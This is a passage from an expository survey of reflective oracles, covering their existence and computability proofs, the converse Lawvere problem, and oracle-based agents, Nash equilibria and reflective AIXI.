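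**What a fixed point provides.** A fixed point is a pair of tables that belongs to its own set of updates. At a fixed point, the forecast for M must be at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps. It can be at most one minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. For T = 0, these bounds are just 0 and 1, and each use of the forecasting conditions extends them by one more step. As T grows, they become

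P(M outputs 1) ≤ forecast for M ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M outputs 0 or 1 with probability one, the two ends are equal and the forecast is exactly right. Otherwise, the forecast lies between the two ends, which differ because M may not halt. The forecast is the cutoff q, and the answer table follows the rule for a reflective oracle.

The fixed-point theorem requires each set of updates to be non-empty, closed and convex. Each entry in an updated table either must equal one required number or can be any number from 0 to 1, regardless of the other entries. Each set of updates therefore has at least one member and contains all its limit points and every weighted average of its members.

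**Closed graph.** The theorem also requires that if a sequence of pairs of tables converges, and a sequence of permitted updates, one for each pair, converges too, then the limit of the updates is a permitted update of the limiting pair.

The new forecasts pass this test because sums and products preserve limits. For the new answers, if the limiting forecast for M is above p, then the forecasts in the sequence are eventually above p, so the new answers are eventually 1 and their limit is 1, as required. The same reasoning applies if the limiting forecast is below p.

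The proof needs the oracle to be free to answer at random when the forecast equals the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the forecasts are 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. The new answer is 1 every time, so the closed graph condition requires the map to permit the answer 1 at a forecast of exactly 0.5. Forecasts that approach 0.5 from below require it to permit 0 too. Convexity then requires it to permit every probability of answering 1 between 0 and 1. If the definition required a definite answer at equality, this step would fail, as it must, since no such oracle could answer the liar.

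**The fixed-point theorem.** Luitzen Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point. Shizuo Kakutani extended the result to maps that send points to convex sets, and Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952. Fan's version says that a map with these properties on a compact convex space has a fixed point, and the appendix of Fallenstein and colleagues' paper uses it to prove that a reflective oracle exists.

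Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment on an earlier forum post, Fallenstein (2015), *Multibit reflective oracles*, that checking the closed graph condition with sequences is enough only if a notion of distance can describe convergence in the space. Wyeth added that the space here meets this requirement because its lists are countable.

We can fix some answers in advance by keeping those entries of the answer table constant and applying the same argument to the rest. For larger alphabets, Wyeth and colleagues replace each forecast with a list of probabilities that sum to one. Weighted averages of such lists also sum to one, so the same proof works.

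The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not show how to find it, and applying the map repeatedly can fail to reach it. For the liar with threshold 0.5, with its whole run treated as a single step, the fixed point is (0.5, 0.5), where the first number is the answer probability and the second is the forecast. Starting from (1, 0), the map gives (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and then (1, 0) again, so the process cycles forever. Leike and colleagues describe the general proof as non-constructive and note that it uses the axiom of choice.

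### A finite proof using Nash equilibrium

For some finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that needs only Nash's theorem. The programs in such a set may call the oracle only on queries in the set, and each may make at most B calls, for some fixed number B. The liar's query about itself forms such a set with B = 1. An open-ended binary search does not qualify, because there is no limit on the number of thresholds it may test.

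The proof turns the queries into a game in which every player chooses 0 or 1. Each query has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 will be the oracle's probability of answering 1. Choosing 0 gives the main player utility p, the query's threshold. Choosing 1 gives an expected utility equal to the probability that the query's program outputs 1. The best response is 1 if this probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and the main player is indifferent if the two are equal. These are the conditions in the definition of a reflective oracle.

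The payoff for choosing 1 depends on the answers the program would receive from the oracle, so some players must supply those answers. The main players cannot, because if a program asks about itself, its main player's payoff would depend on that player's own choice in the wrong way. A program that asks the same question twice also needs two independent answers. Each main player therefore has B copy players, who choose independently but must end up with the same probability of choosing 1.

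An auxiliary player keeps each copy player in line through a variant of Matching Pennies. Their payoffs, with the copy player's first, depend on what the main player does:

| | Main 0, auxiliary 0 | Main 0, auxiliary 1 | Main 1, auxiliary 0 | Main 1, auxiliary 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Copy 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The copy player wants to match the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 only by matching the main player when the copy player does not. If the main player chooses 1 with probability m and the copy player chooses 1 with probability c, the auxiliary player earns on average c(1 − m) from choosing 0 and m(1 − c) from choosing 1, a difference of c − m.

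If c were greater than m, the auxiliary player would choose 0. The copy player would match it, making c equal to 0, which cannot be greater than m. If c were less than m, both would choose 1, making c equal to 1, which cannot be less than m. Every Nash equilibrium therefore has c = m.

With n queries, the game has n main players, nB copy players and nB auxiliary players, for a total of n(2B + 1). Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and the main players' probabilities in it give an oracle that follows the rule on all n queries.

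The game for the liar with threshold 0.3 needs three players: main, copy and auxiliary. Let c be the probability that the copy player chooses 1. The main player earns 0.3 from choosing 0 and an average of 1 − c from choosing 1, because the liar outputs 1 when it receives the answer 0. At equilibrium, the main player also chooses 1 with probability c, and 1 − c = 0.3, so both players choose 1 with probability 0.7. This matches the answer probability we found directly from the definition. The auxiliary player chooses each action half the time, which keeps the copy player indifferent.

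Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find a suitable oracle for one of these finite sets. Proving that a single oracle exists for every program still requires the proof for the infinite case.

### The converse Lawvere problem

A reflective oracle also allows a table that contains its own diagonal rule. The table has a row for each program i that uses the oracle, and the entry E(i, n) is the completed probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. As Wyeth and colleagues observe, completion does not change a program that already gives proper probabilities. Every probability rule that a program can compute with the oracle therefore appears as a row of the table.

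Programs with the oracle can also compute the table. The rule 1 − E(n, n) must then appear as some row k, so E(k, k) = 1 − E(k, k). With definite answers this would be a contradiction, but here it means that E(k, k) is 1/2.

Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* poses the converse Lawvere problem, which is to find a similar table with continuous rules in place of computable ones. Formally, each agent in a space X has a policy, a continuous function from the agent it observes to its probability of acting. The map from agents to policies must be continuous and must reach every policy in [0, 1]^X, the space of all such functions.

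A positive answer would also connect Lawvere's theorem, which underlies quines and the halting problem, to Brouwer's theorem and its relatives, which underlie Nash equilibria and reflective oracles. If X existed, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow directly from Lawvere's. The table of oracle programs cannot provide an independent proof of that case, because the proof that reflective oracles exist already uses a generalization of Brouwer's theorem.

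Garrabrant first asked for a stronger correspondence, in which each policy belongs to exactly one agent and the map is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. If such a correspondence existed, Lawvere's argument would give a continuous way to choose a fixed point for every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, but none exists. For any small positive ε, the only fixed point of (1 − ε)y is 0, and the only fixed point of (1 − ε)y + ε is 1. Both functions approach y as ε approaches 0, so a continuous choice would have to assign both 0 and 1 to the function y.

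*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) gives a negative answer to the original question for every space X for which [0, 1]^X has the exponential topology. In that topology, a family of policies varies continuously exactly when each response depends continuously on both the policy's position in the family and the agent observed. The argument starts from the fact that Lawvere's proof is constructive, since it obtains the fixed point directly from the map. Brouwer's theorem is not constructive in general, so the map would have to encode everything non-constructive about the theorem.

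That step looks doubtful for the interval [0, 1], the case McCallum's theorem covers. Every computable continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point, because bisection either tests a number that is itself a fixed point or never meets a tie and converges to one. Computable functions without computable fixed points appear only in two or more dimensions. Higuchi reports McCallum's theorem and its conditions in the October 2026 edition of the survey but does not reproduce the proof. Unless the step can be repaired, the original question remains open.

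McCallum also describes a way around the obstacle that uses two topologies on the same set of agents, which are bit strings of uncountable length. An agent's policy varies continuously with the agent in the finer topology, and each policy responds continuously to observed agents in the coarser one. An earlier version, claimed as a solution in the comments on Garrabrant's post, used a single topology, and Alex Mennen pointed out a problem with that. With two topologies and a further compatibility condition, McCallum recovers Brouwer's theorem from a generalized form of Lawvere's.

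In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) obtain a positive answer by changing the underlying logic. They construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail. In this universe, the natural numbers map onto the interval [0, 1] and also onto the set of all infinite sequences of numbers from [0, 1]. Such a sequence is a function from the natural numbers to [0, 1], so the second map takes a set onto its own space of rules. Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in every finite dimension in this universe.

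The construction uses a sequence of numbers in [0, 1] that Joseph Miller discovered. More than one infinite string of bits usually encodes the sequence, just as 0.0111… and 0.1000… are both binary expansions of 1/2. If program n computes the same number in [0, 1] from every encoding of the sequence, then that number is the sequence's nth term.

Cantor's method of nested intervals normally produces a number missing from any such sequence. At each stage, it compares a term with two overlapping ranges and picks an interval that avoids the term. When the term lies in the overlap, either interval will do, and the program's choice may depend on the encoding. The final number can therefore vary with the encoding, and Miller's condition does not require the sequence to contain any of the possible results. As with a reflective oracle, programs can approximate the values they need but cannot always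 settle close cases the same way. Bauer and Hanson's result holds inside their universe and does not answer Garrabrant's question for ordinary topological spaces.

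## How far reflective oracles are from being computable

The fixed-point theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find its answers. To ask how hard those answers are to find, we need a scale of difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues use four levels, which apply to any rule that assigns a number to each input:

| Level | What some program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Output the exact value and halt | 1 if a whole number is prime, 0 if not |
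| Estimable | Output an approximation as close as the user requests | The square root of a whole number |
| Lower semicomputable | Output rising lower bounds that converge to the value | The probability that a coin-flipping program halts |
| Limit-computable | Output guesses that converge to the value, from any direction | The probability that a coin-flipping program never halts |

Each level includes the levels above it in the table. We can bound a halting probability from below by running the program for k steps on every sequence of k coin flips, finding the fraction of sequences on which it halts, and increasing k. If the bound has reached 0.4, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, because the program may halt later on other sequences. Subtracting each bound from 1 gives guesses that fall towards the probability of never halting.

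Lower bounds are enough to estimate probabilities that are known to add up to one. If a program is certain to output 0 or 1, and the lower bounds for 1 and 0 have reached 0.598 and 0.401, then the probability of 1 is between 0.598 and 0.599. A measure assigns probabilities to sequences with none of the probability missing, so every lower semicomputable measure is estimable.

A reflective oracle's answer probabilities are never estimable, but for some oracles they are limit-computable.

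### No reflective oracle is estimable

The hypothesis class of a reflective oracle consists of the measures it produces by completing programs. If the oracle were estimable, every measure in its class would be estimable too. An ordinary program could find a measure's values by binary search, replacing each oracle call with its own calculation. It would estimate the oracle's probability of answering 1 to within 1/4, then use the answer 1 if the estimate was at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The oracle itself gives the chosen answer with positive probability, so the search would still find the right values.

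The class also contains every estimable measure, whichever oracle we use, because a program can sample from such a measure without calling the oracle. The class would then be exactly the set of estimable measures. But Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class always has a member that dominates all the others. That member would be an estimable predictor that dominates every estimable measure, and the opposing-sequence argument shows that no such predictor can exist.

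According to Kusum, the underlying difficulty is that no program can list exactly the estimable measures, because no program can always tell which candidates have probabilities that add up to one. But a program can easily list all programs that use an oracle, and a reflective oracle turns each of them into a proper measure. If the oracle were estimable, this would give a list of exactly the estimable measures, which no program can produce.

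There is also a direct proof, based on a program that Leike and colleagues use for a related result. The program estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about the program itself with threshold 1/2. It does this without calling the oracle. It outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The procedure is deterministic, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer the query with certainty. An error of less than 1/3 is small enough to identify the oracle's answer, so the program outputs the opposite.

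Unlike the ordinary liar, which receives only random answers, this program calculates the answer probability without any randomness, and the contradiction depends on that.

### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues call this surprising, because the original existence proof left open whether the completed probabilities were in the arithmetical hierarchy at all. That hierarchy is the standard classification of uncomputable problems, and limit-computable functions are near the bottom of it.

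The proof describes a search through finite tables, with all possible queries listed in a fixed order. A table at level k gives the oracle's probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Level 1 has three possible tables, because the single entry may be 0, 1/2 or 1. Level 2 has 25, and level 10 has about 10³⁰. A table at level k + 1 extends a table at level k if none of the old entries changes by more than 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

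To test a table, the search runs every program in the first k queries for at most k steps, on every possible sequence of coin flips. If a program calls the oracle on a query whose table entry is t, it receives the answer 1 with probability t − 2⁻ᵏ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − t − 2⁻ᵏ, with negative numbers counting as 0. Otherwise it stops without an output. It also stops if the query is not in the table. The results are therefore lower bounds on the program's output probabilities.

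A table passes the test if the entry for each query is 1 whenever the program's calculated probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold p, and 0 whenever its calculated probability of outputting 0 is above 1 − p. The test takes finite time.

Suppose the liar with threshold 1/2 comes first in the order and takes five steps to run. At levels 1 to 4 it never finishes, so any entry passes. At level 5, an entry t gives the liar a calculated probability of 1 − t − 1/32 of outputting 1 and t − 1/32 of outputting 0. If t is below 15/32, the probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and the test requires t to be 1. If t is above 17/32, the probability of outputting 0 is above 1/2, and the test requires t to be 0. Only 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32 pass. By level 10, the entry must be within 1/1,024 of 1/2.

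The search moves from each table to an extension that passes the test, and backtracks when there is none. If it chose 0 for the liar's entry at level 2, levels 3 to 5 could raise the entry to at most 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 7/32. That is too low, so the search would have to go back and choose a different value for it.

The search never runs out of tables because rounding any reflective oracle's answers at each level gives an infinite branch of tables that pass the test. The calculated probabilities never exceed the true ones, so the test could reject one of these tables only if the oracle broke its own rule. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, and the search is fully explicit, but this step relies on the earlier theorem that reflective oracles exist.

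Each level has finitely many tables, so the search's choice of table at any given level can change only finitely often. Once the choice at level k stops changing, later levels can change the entries by at most 2⁻ᵏ in total, so the latest entry for each query converges.

The limit is reflective because the calculated probabilities never fall along a branch and they converge to the true ones. They never fall because, although moving from level k to level k + 1 may lower an entry by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, the safety margin shrinks by the same amount. If a program outputs 1 with probability above p, the calculation eventually confirms it, and every later table must give the answer 1. The same holds for 0. The margin in the 2016 paper's definition is half as large, which is too small for this argument, and Wyeth and colleagues use the larger one.

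They also adapt the search to oracles with a single cutoff for each symbol. For each program, input and symbol, a table's entries may not rise as the threshold rises, and at most one entry may lie strictly between 0 and 1. Across the symbols, the highest thresholds with answer 1 must add up to at most one, and the lowest thresholds with answer 0 must add up to at least one. These two conditions force the limiting cutoffs to add up to exactly one.

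The search never indicates that its current answer is final. For example, if a program counts to a million and then outputs 1, the wrong entry 0 for the query with threshold 1/2 passes every test until the search reaches a level of about a million. Leike and colleagues compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be accurate if the procedure has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is. A better search could not remove this limitation, because if a program could calculate how long to wait for a given precision, the oracle would be estimable, which is impossible.

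### The range of classes

If an oracle is limit-computable, so are the predictions of every measure in its class. Wyeth and colleagues therefore place the class between the estimable measures and the measures with limit-computable predictions. The class is larger than the set of estimable measures because its dominating member is not estimable.

The class of measures for a limit-computable reflective oracle is also smaller than the set of measures with limit-computable predictions, by an argument that Leike and colleagues use to show that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Consider the infinite sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. This sequence is limit-computable, since we can guess 0 for each program until we see it halt. If the class contained the measure that gives this sequence probability 1, queries with threshold 1/2 would reveal each bit with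 certainty. Programs with the oracle could then solve the halting problem, and so could determine when a series of guesses has stopped changing by more than a given amount. This would let them calculate the oracle's own answer probabilities to within 1/3 without any randomness. One of them could then output the opposite of the oracle's more likely answer about its own output, which contradicts the definition of a reflective oracle.

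Other reflective oracles can solve the halting problem, because they store the halting sequence in the completions of a looping program. By the argument above, these oracles are not limit-computable. Most oracles that store a sequence this way are not limit-computable either, because there are uncountably many sequences and only countably many programs that could produce the guesses.

Every measure is computable from some reflective oracle, but no single oracle computes them all, because each oracle computes only countably many. Kusum shows that one member of an oracle's class of measures can contain enough information to compute every other member. The construction starts from a dominating predictor and changes its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on. Each new forecast is 1/3 + p/3, where p is one probability from one hypothesis. For example, a probability of 0.4 becomes a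 forecast of about 0.467, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers it. Any infinite sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the changes reduce the predictor's probability for a sequence by a factor of at most 3, and the predictor still dominates the class.

Wyeth and colleagues ask which measures belong to the class of every reflective oracle. All the estimable measures do, and they leave open whether there are any others. The tree of tables suggests that there are none. Suppose a measure ν is not estimable, and consider the programs one at a time:

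1. If every infinite branch that passes the tests completed the first program to ν, we could estimate ν by discarding failed tables until all the remaining ones agreed closely enough.
2. Since ν is not estimable, some branch must complete the program to a different measure.
3. Keep only the branches whose completion differs from ν by at least some fixed amount on a particular finite sequence, chosen so that at least one branch remains.
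4. Repeat with the next program, using only the remaining branches.

The space of oracles is compact, so at least one branch survives all the steps. The limit of that branch is a reflective oracle with which no program completes to ν.

### Comparison with AIXI

Leike proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, but its reflective counterpart can be. Leike and colleagues proved that, for every environment in the class, a program with access to the oracle can compute an exactly optimal policy. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the policy's action probabilities.

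AIXI plans with a mixture of semimeasures, whose predictions may be only limit-computable. Completion replaces the semimeasures with measures, whose values programs with the oracle can estimate to any precision. Ties between actions can keep guesses about AIXI's choices from settling, but they are no problem for the reflective agent, because a reflective oracle can break them with a fixed probability. Every environment in the class also has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that programs with the oracle typically cannot compute it. The reflective agent therefore differs from AIXI and has a different list of environments, so computing its choices would not give AIXI's.

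### Oracles with limited resources

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* examines whether an oracle could be computable if it only had to be right about programs that finish quickly. Limiting each program's running time isn't enough to achieve this. Suppose a program takes a number n, simulates a second program for n steps and, if the second program hasn't finished, queries the oracle for the first program's output on the input 2ⁿ. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes n + 1 digits, so each run is fast relative to its own input. Starting from n = 10, the limit rises to 1,024 steps, then to a number of steps with 309 decimal digits. The limit keeps growing this way, so the oracle would have to report the output of every program that halts, however long it ran.

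The post instead sets one budget for the whole chain of calls. If a program starts with a budget of f(n), every program it queries the oracle about, and every program those programs query about in turn, must keep both its running time and its query length within f(n). Only finitely many queries fit within that length, so a consistent set of answers requires only a finite equilibrium, much like the one in the proof based on Nash's theorem. The post concludes that these oracles are explicitly computable.

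Programs with the same budget can still query the oracle about themselves and one another, and the oracle may still answer at random when a probability equals the threshold. It may give any answer about programs that exceed the budget or might run forever, so an agent can use it to predict an opponent with the same budget but not one with more time.

The limited oracle is still powerful. A long computation that needs little memory can be split into short pieces, with each program doing a few steps and passing the intermediate state to the next in a query. A single query can also determine whether any of enormously many possible solutions works. A program that tries a random string of m bits succeeds with probability 0 if no solution exists and at least 2⁻ᵐ otherwise, so a query with a threshold between the two can separate the cases. A polynomial budget is therefore enough for every problem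 that an ordinary program can solve with polynomial memory. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time, so an agent with that budget could use the oracle but probably could not compute it.

These results are preliminary. The post presents them as about two hours' work, and a commenter objects that the existence proof isn't rigorous, though the commenter expects it to work. The post also suggests that the method could produce a reflective version of AIXItl, but does not construct one. AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

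Computable approximations also make it harder for agents to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues observe that real players have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other must stop somewhere. They consider a reflective oracle one possible model of how it stops, but find it hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same one. If two agents stop searching for a limit-computable oracle at different times, they may have different tables and so may mispredict each other, even if both tables have passed every test so far.

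## Choosing actions with a reflective oracle

An agent choosing between two actions has to compare their expected utilities, but a reflective oracle compares a program's output probability with a threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues write a program whose output probability depends on the difference between the utilities, so the agent can use the oracle to compare them. The resulting agent can reason about a world that contains it.

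### An agent that makes one oracle call

The agent follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they would cause. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a robot in a simulated physical world. To evaluate an action, the robot considers what would happen if that action replaced the output signal of its decision-making component and everything else worked as usual.

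The agent's model of the world is a program that can use the oracle. Given an action, the program simulates what would follow and returns an outcome, and a utility function assigns that outcome a number between 0 and 1. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, the program first picks a possible world at random, using the probabilities the agent assigns to each.

Suppose the available actions are 0 and 1. A program E runs the world model once with each action and obtains two utilities, u(0) and u(1). It then outputs 1 with probability

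(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

and otherwise outputs 0. The agent queries the oracle about E with threshold 1/2 and takes whichever action the oracle returns.

For example, suppose action 0 earns $20, action 1 earns $15, and utility is the number of dollars divided by 20. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent earns $20. Now suppose the agent assigns probability 0.3 to a different world, in which action 1 earns $20 and action 0 earns nothing. The expected utilities become 0.7 for action 0 and 0.825 for action 1. E now outputs 1 with probability 0.5625, which is above 1/2, so the agent takes action 1.

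To prove that the agent always maximizes expected utility, write U(a) for the expected utility of action a. Averaging over all the randomness in E gives

P(E outputs 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) is greater than U(0), so the oracle must answer 1. It is below 1/2 exactly when U(0) is greater, so the oracle must answer 0. If U(1) and U(0) are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal. Conversely, if the agent's action always maximizes expected utility, then the oracle's answers about E follow the rule for a reflective oracle.

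The oracle's answer depends on E's output probability, so E needs to sample each action's outcome only once, even though a single run may give a misleading comparison.

The agent chooses an action by making one oracle call, without running E or the world model. Running the world model could start an endless regress of simulations, because it may contain the agent itself or other agents that predict it. Since the agent only makes this call, it always halts, and Fallenstein and colleagues note that any world model can therefore safely run the agent as one of its parts. They require only that the world model halts with probability one for each action. The agent's query contains E, E contains the world model, and the world model may contain the agent, but Kleene's recursion theorem allows this circularity in the code.

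With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the third with the winner, and so on. For utilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the first comparison has an output probability of 0.75 in favour of the second action. The second comparison has an output probability of 0.4 in favour of the third action, so the agent keeps the second action. Choosing among k actions takes k − 1 oracle calls.

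An earlier version of this agent used set theory instead of programs. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) describes a device that takes two sentences, one stating that action a is strictly better than action b and the other stating the reverse. The device identifies the true sentence if there is one, and otherwise may answer at random. It only has to handle sentences that, when true, remain true under small enough changes to its own answer probabilities. A strict preference meets this condition if utility varies continuously with those probabilities, but an exact tie does not. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano proposed using programs that can call an oracle. He had discussed this idea with Scott Aaronson and worked it out with Jessica Taylor in 2013.

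### Several agents and Nash equilibrium

The same construction also works when the world contains several of these agents. Each agent's world model sets that agent's action and runs all the other agents' programs. Each of those programs makes its own oracle call, and separate calls are independent, so the agents' actions are independent too. The probability that the oracle answers 1 to an agent's query is therefore that agent's mixed strategy.

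Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rule on every agent's query. An agent's mixed strategy is a best response if it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected utility. The single-agent result shows that this holds exactly when the oracle follows its rule on that agent's query, and applying it to every agent proves the theorem.

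Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, at least when each player has two actions and the game is given by a table of rational payoffs. The existence theorem provides an oracle whose answers to the agents' queries are fixed at the equilibrium probabilities and which follows the rule on all other queries. This oracle also follows the rule on the agents' queries because the probabilities are an equilibrium.

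**Matching Pennies.** Let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player earns y on average from heads and 1 − y from tails, so the first player's program outputs 1 with probability

(y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.

The second player earns 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so by the same calculation its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make x equal to 1. The second player's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so y would have to be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would have to be 0 and y would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So y must be 1/2. The second player's program must then output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, since otherwise y would be 0 or 1, so x is also 1/2.

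These are the equations a = b and b = 1 − a that had no solution for players with definite choices. The oracle supplies all the randomness, since neither player's program contains a coin flip.

Reflective oracles also bear on an old puzzle about mixed strategies, which is that a player at equilibrium is indifferent between the actions and so has no reason to randomize in any particular proportion. Suppose the first player earns only 0.8 for matching on tails. If y is the probability that the second player shows heads, the first player is now indifferent when y = 0.8(1 − y). The second player must therefore show heads with probability 4/9, although the second player's own payoffs have not changed. A reflective agent acts on the oracle's answer, and 4/9 is the only answer probability consistent with the rest of the oracle, so the agent does not need its own reason for choosing 4/9.

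Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition to self-ratification, which the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best consequences once the agent treats its choice of that action as evidence. In Matching Pennies between accurate predictors, a player who chooses heads has evidence that the opponent will play the winning response to heads, and so would rather have chosen tails. Choosing tails has the same problem. Tossing a fair coin is self-ratifying because the opponent cannot exploit it.

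**The Prisoner's Dilemma.** Let action 1 be cooperation. Defecting earns 1/3 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so E outputs 1, for "cooperate", with probability

(−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3.

This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent defects. An exact copy makes the same query and also defects, so each earns 1/3, although both would have earned 2/3 by cooperating. The copies always choose the same action, but E is calculated by changing one player's action while keeping the other's fixed.

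In reply to a commenter on the 2014 post, Fallenstein confirmed that the framework leads to mutual defection in this game, but added that this was not meant as a recommendation. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* raises the question of whether agents with a reflective oracle can do better than a Nash equilibrium. Using a different reflective oracle would not help here, because all of them must answer 0. To do better, the agents would have to compare different quantities, for example by treating their own choice as evidence about the copy's.

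### Sequences of actions

An agent that acts repeatedly has to compare the long-term values of its actions, which depend on what it will do later. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program with the oracle can estimate an environment's probabilities to any precision, another program with the oracle can follow an exactly optimal policy in that environment.

The program first estimates the value of each action by looking ahead a finite number of steps. It averages over the possible percepts at each step and assumes the best available action at the next. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ, everything after the first k steps contributes at most γᵏ to the value. When γ = 0.9, looking 44 steps ahead leaves an error of less than 0.01. Even with only two actions and two percepts, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sequences of that length, but programs in this theory have no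 time limit.

As with AIXI, estimates cannot settle an exact tie, so a program that waits for one action to come out ahead will never halt. Stopping at a fixed precision would produce only an almost optimal policy.

Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to make the final comparison. For actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), they construct a program that outputs α with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.

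The agent queries the oracle about this program with threshold 1/2. In the one-shot case, E could produce the right probability by sampling the world once for each action. Here the program can only estimate the values, so it compares a random number with increasingly precise estimates, as in sampling from a completed program. It halts with probability one even if the two values are equal.

### Reflective AIXI

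AIXI's list of environments leaves out any that contain another AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces that list with environments generated by programs that use a reflective oracle.

The construction begins with prediction. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the bits so far and outputs the next bit, but some of these programs may run forever. The oracle completes the programs, and the predictor samples from each completed program by binary search. After each query, it flips a fair coin to decide whether to output the oracle's answer or move to the next threshold.

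If a program outputs 1 with probability 1/3, the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on. The answers are 0, 1, 0, 1, repeating, which are the binary digits of 1/3. The search stops at the kth digit with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3.

The predictor then chooses a hypothesis by rejection sampling. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights, calculates the probability that this hypothesis would have produced the bits so far, and accepts it with that probability. If it rejects the hypothesis, it draws again. Once it accepts one, it outputs that hypothesis's next bit.

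This procedure gives the same result as Bayes' rule. Suppose the candidates are an opponent that always cooperates and one that tosses a fair coin. After one cooperation, the predictor accepts the cooperator every time it draws it and the coin-tosser half the time, which reproduces the Bayesian weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this method works for prior weights that a program can estimate but does not extend to weights that a program can only approximate from below.

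The predictor is itself a program that uses the oracle, so an environment can query the oracle about the predictor and still be on the predictor's list. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor consider an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. Every estimable predictor fails in the environment built this way against it, but the reflective predictor converges to correct predictions here, as it does in every environment that a program with the oracle can generate.

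The solution is for both bits to have probability 1/2. Whenever the predictor's probability for 1 differs from 1/2, the environment outputs with certainty the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the prediction is wrong by more than 1/2. Convergence allows only finitely many errors of this size, so from some point on the predictor must assign exactly 1/2 to each bit. The oracle can then make the environment's output random.

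Reflective AIXI adds planning to this predictor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* notes that a program with the oracle can implement the whole agent. The agent can therefore model environments that contain reasoners as powerful as itself, including other copies of reflective AIXI. According to Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, if it learns that it is in such an environment, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Whether agents that start out uncertain about each other learn this depends on their beliefs.

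### Policies that are optimal against each other

If the players already know each other's programs, they don't need to learn, but their optimal policies are still defined circularly, because each player's environment includes the other players' policies. Wyeth and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to show that a set of mutually optimal policies exists for any game whose probabilities a program can estimate.

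The construction starts with two procedures that only write code. The first takes programs for the game and all the players, and writes a program that estimates the environment one player faces. The second takes that program and writes a program for an optimal policy in that environment. Together they form a procedure that turns any list of player programs into a best response for each player.

The recursion theorem then provides player programs that have their own texts and the texts of all the other players. Each one applies the combined procedure to the list of texts and runs the resulting program, which is by construction a best response to the whole list. It learns the other players' action probabilities by querying the oracle about their code rather than by simulating them, and every step halts.

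The resulting policies form a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, which means that each player's policy is a best response after every history, including histories that the players never produce. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out.

The same programs can play differently with different oracles. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, suppose the oracle's answers make both players cooperate until either defects, and defect forever afterwards. At the start, cooperating has a value of 2/3 and defecting 0.4, so the program that compares them outputs "cooperate" with probability about 0.633. After a defection, cooperating for one more round has a value of 0.3 and defecting 1/3, so the probability is about 0.483. These probabilities are consistent with the oracle's answers, so the existence theorem provides a reflective oracle that gives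 those answers. If the answers instead make both players defect from the beginning, the probability is about 0.483 after every history, which is also consistent. Each player gets a value of 2/3 with the first oracle and 1/3 with the second.

### Whether players are still special

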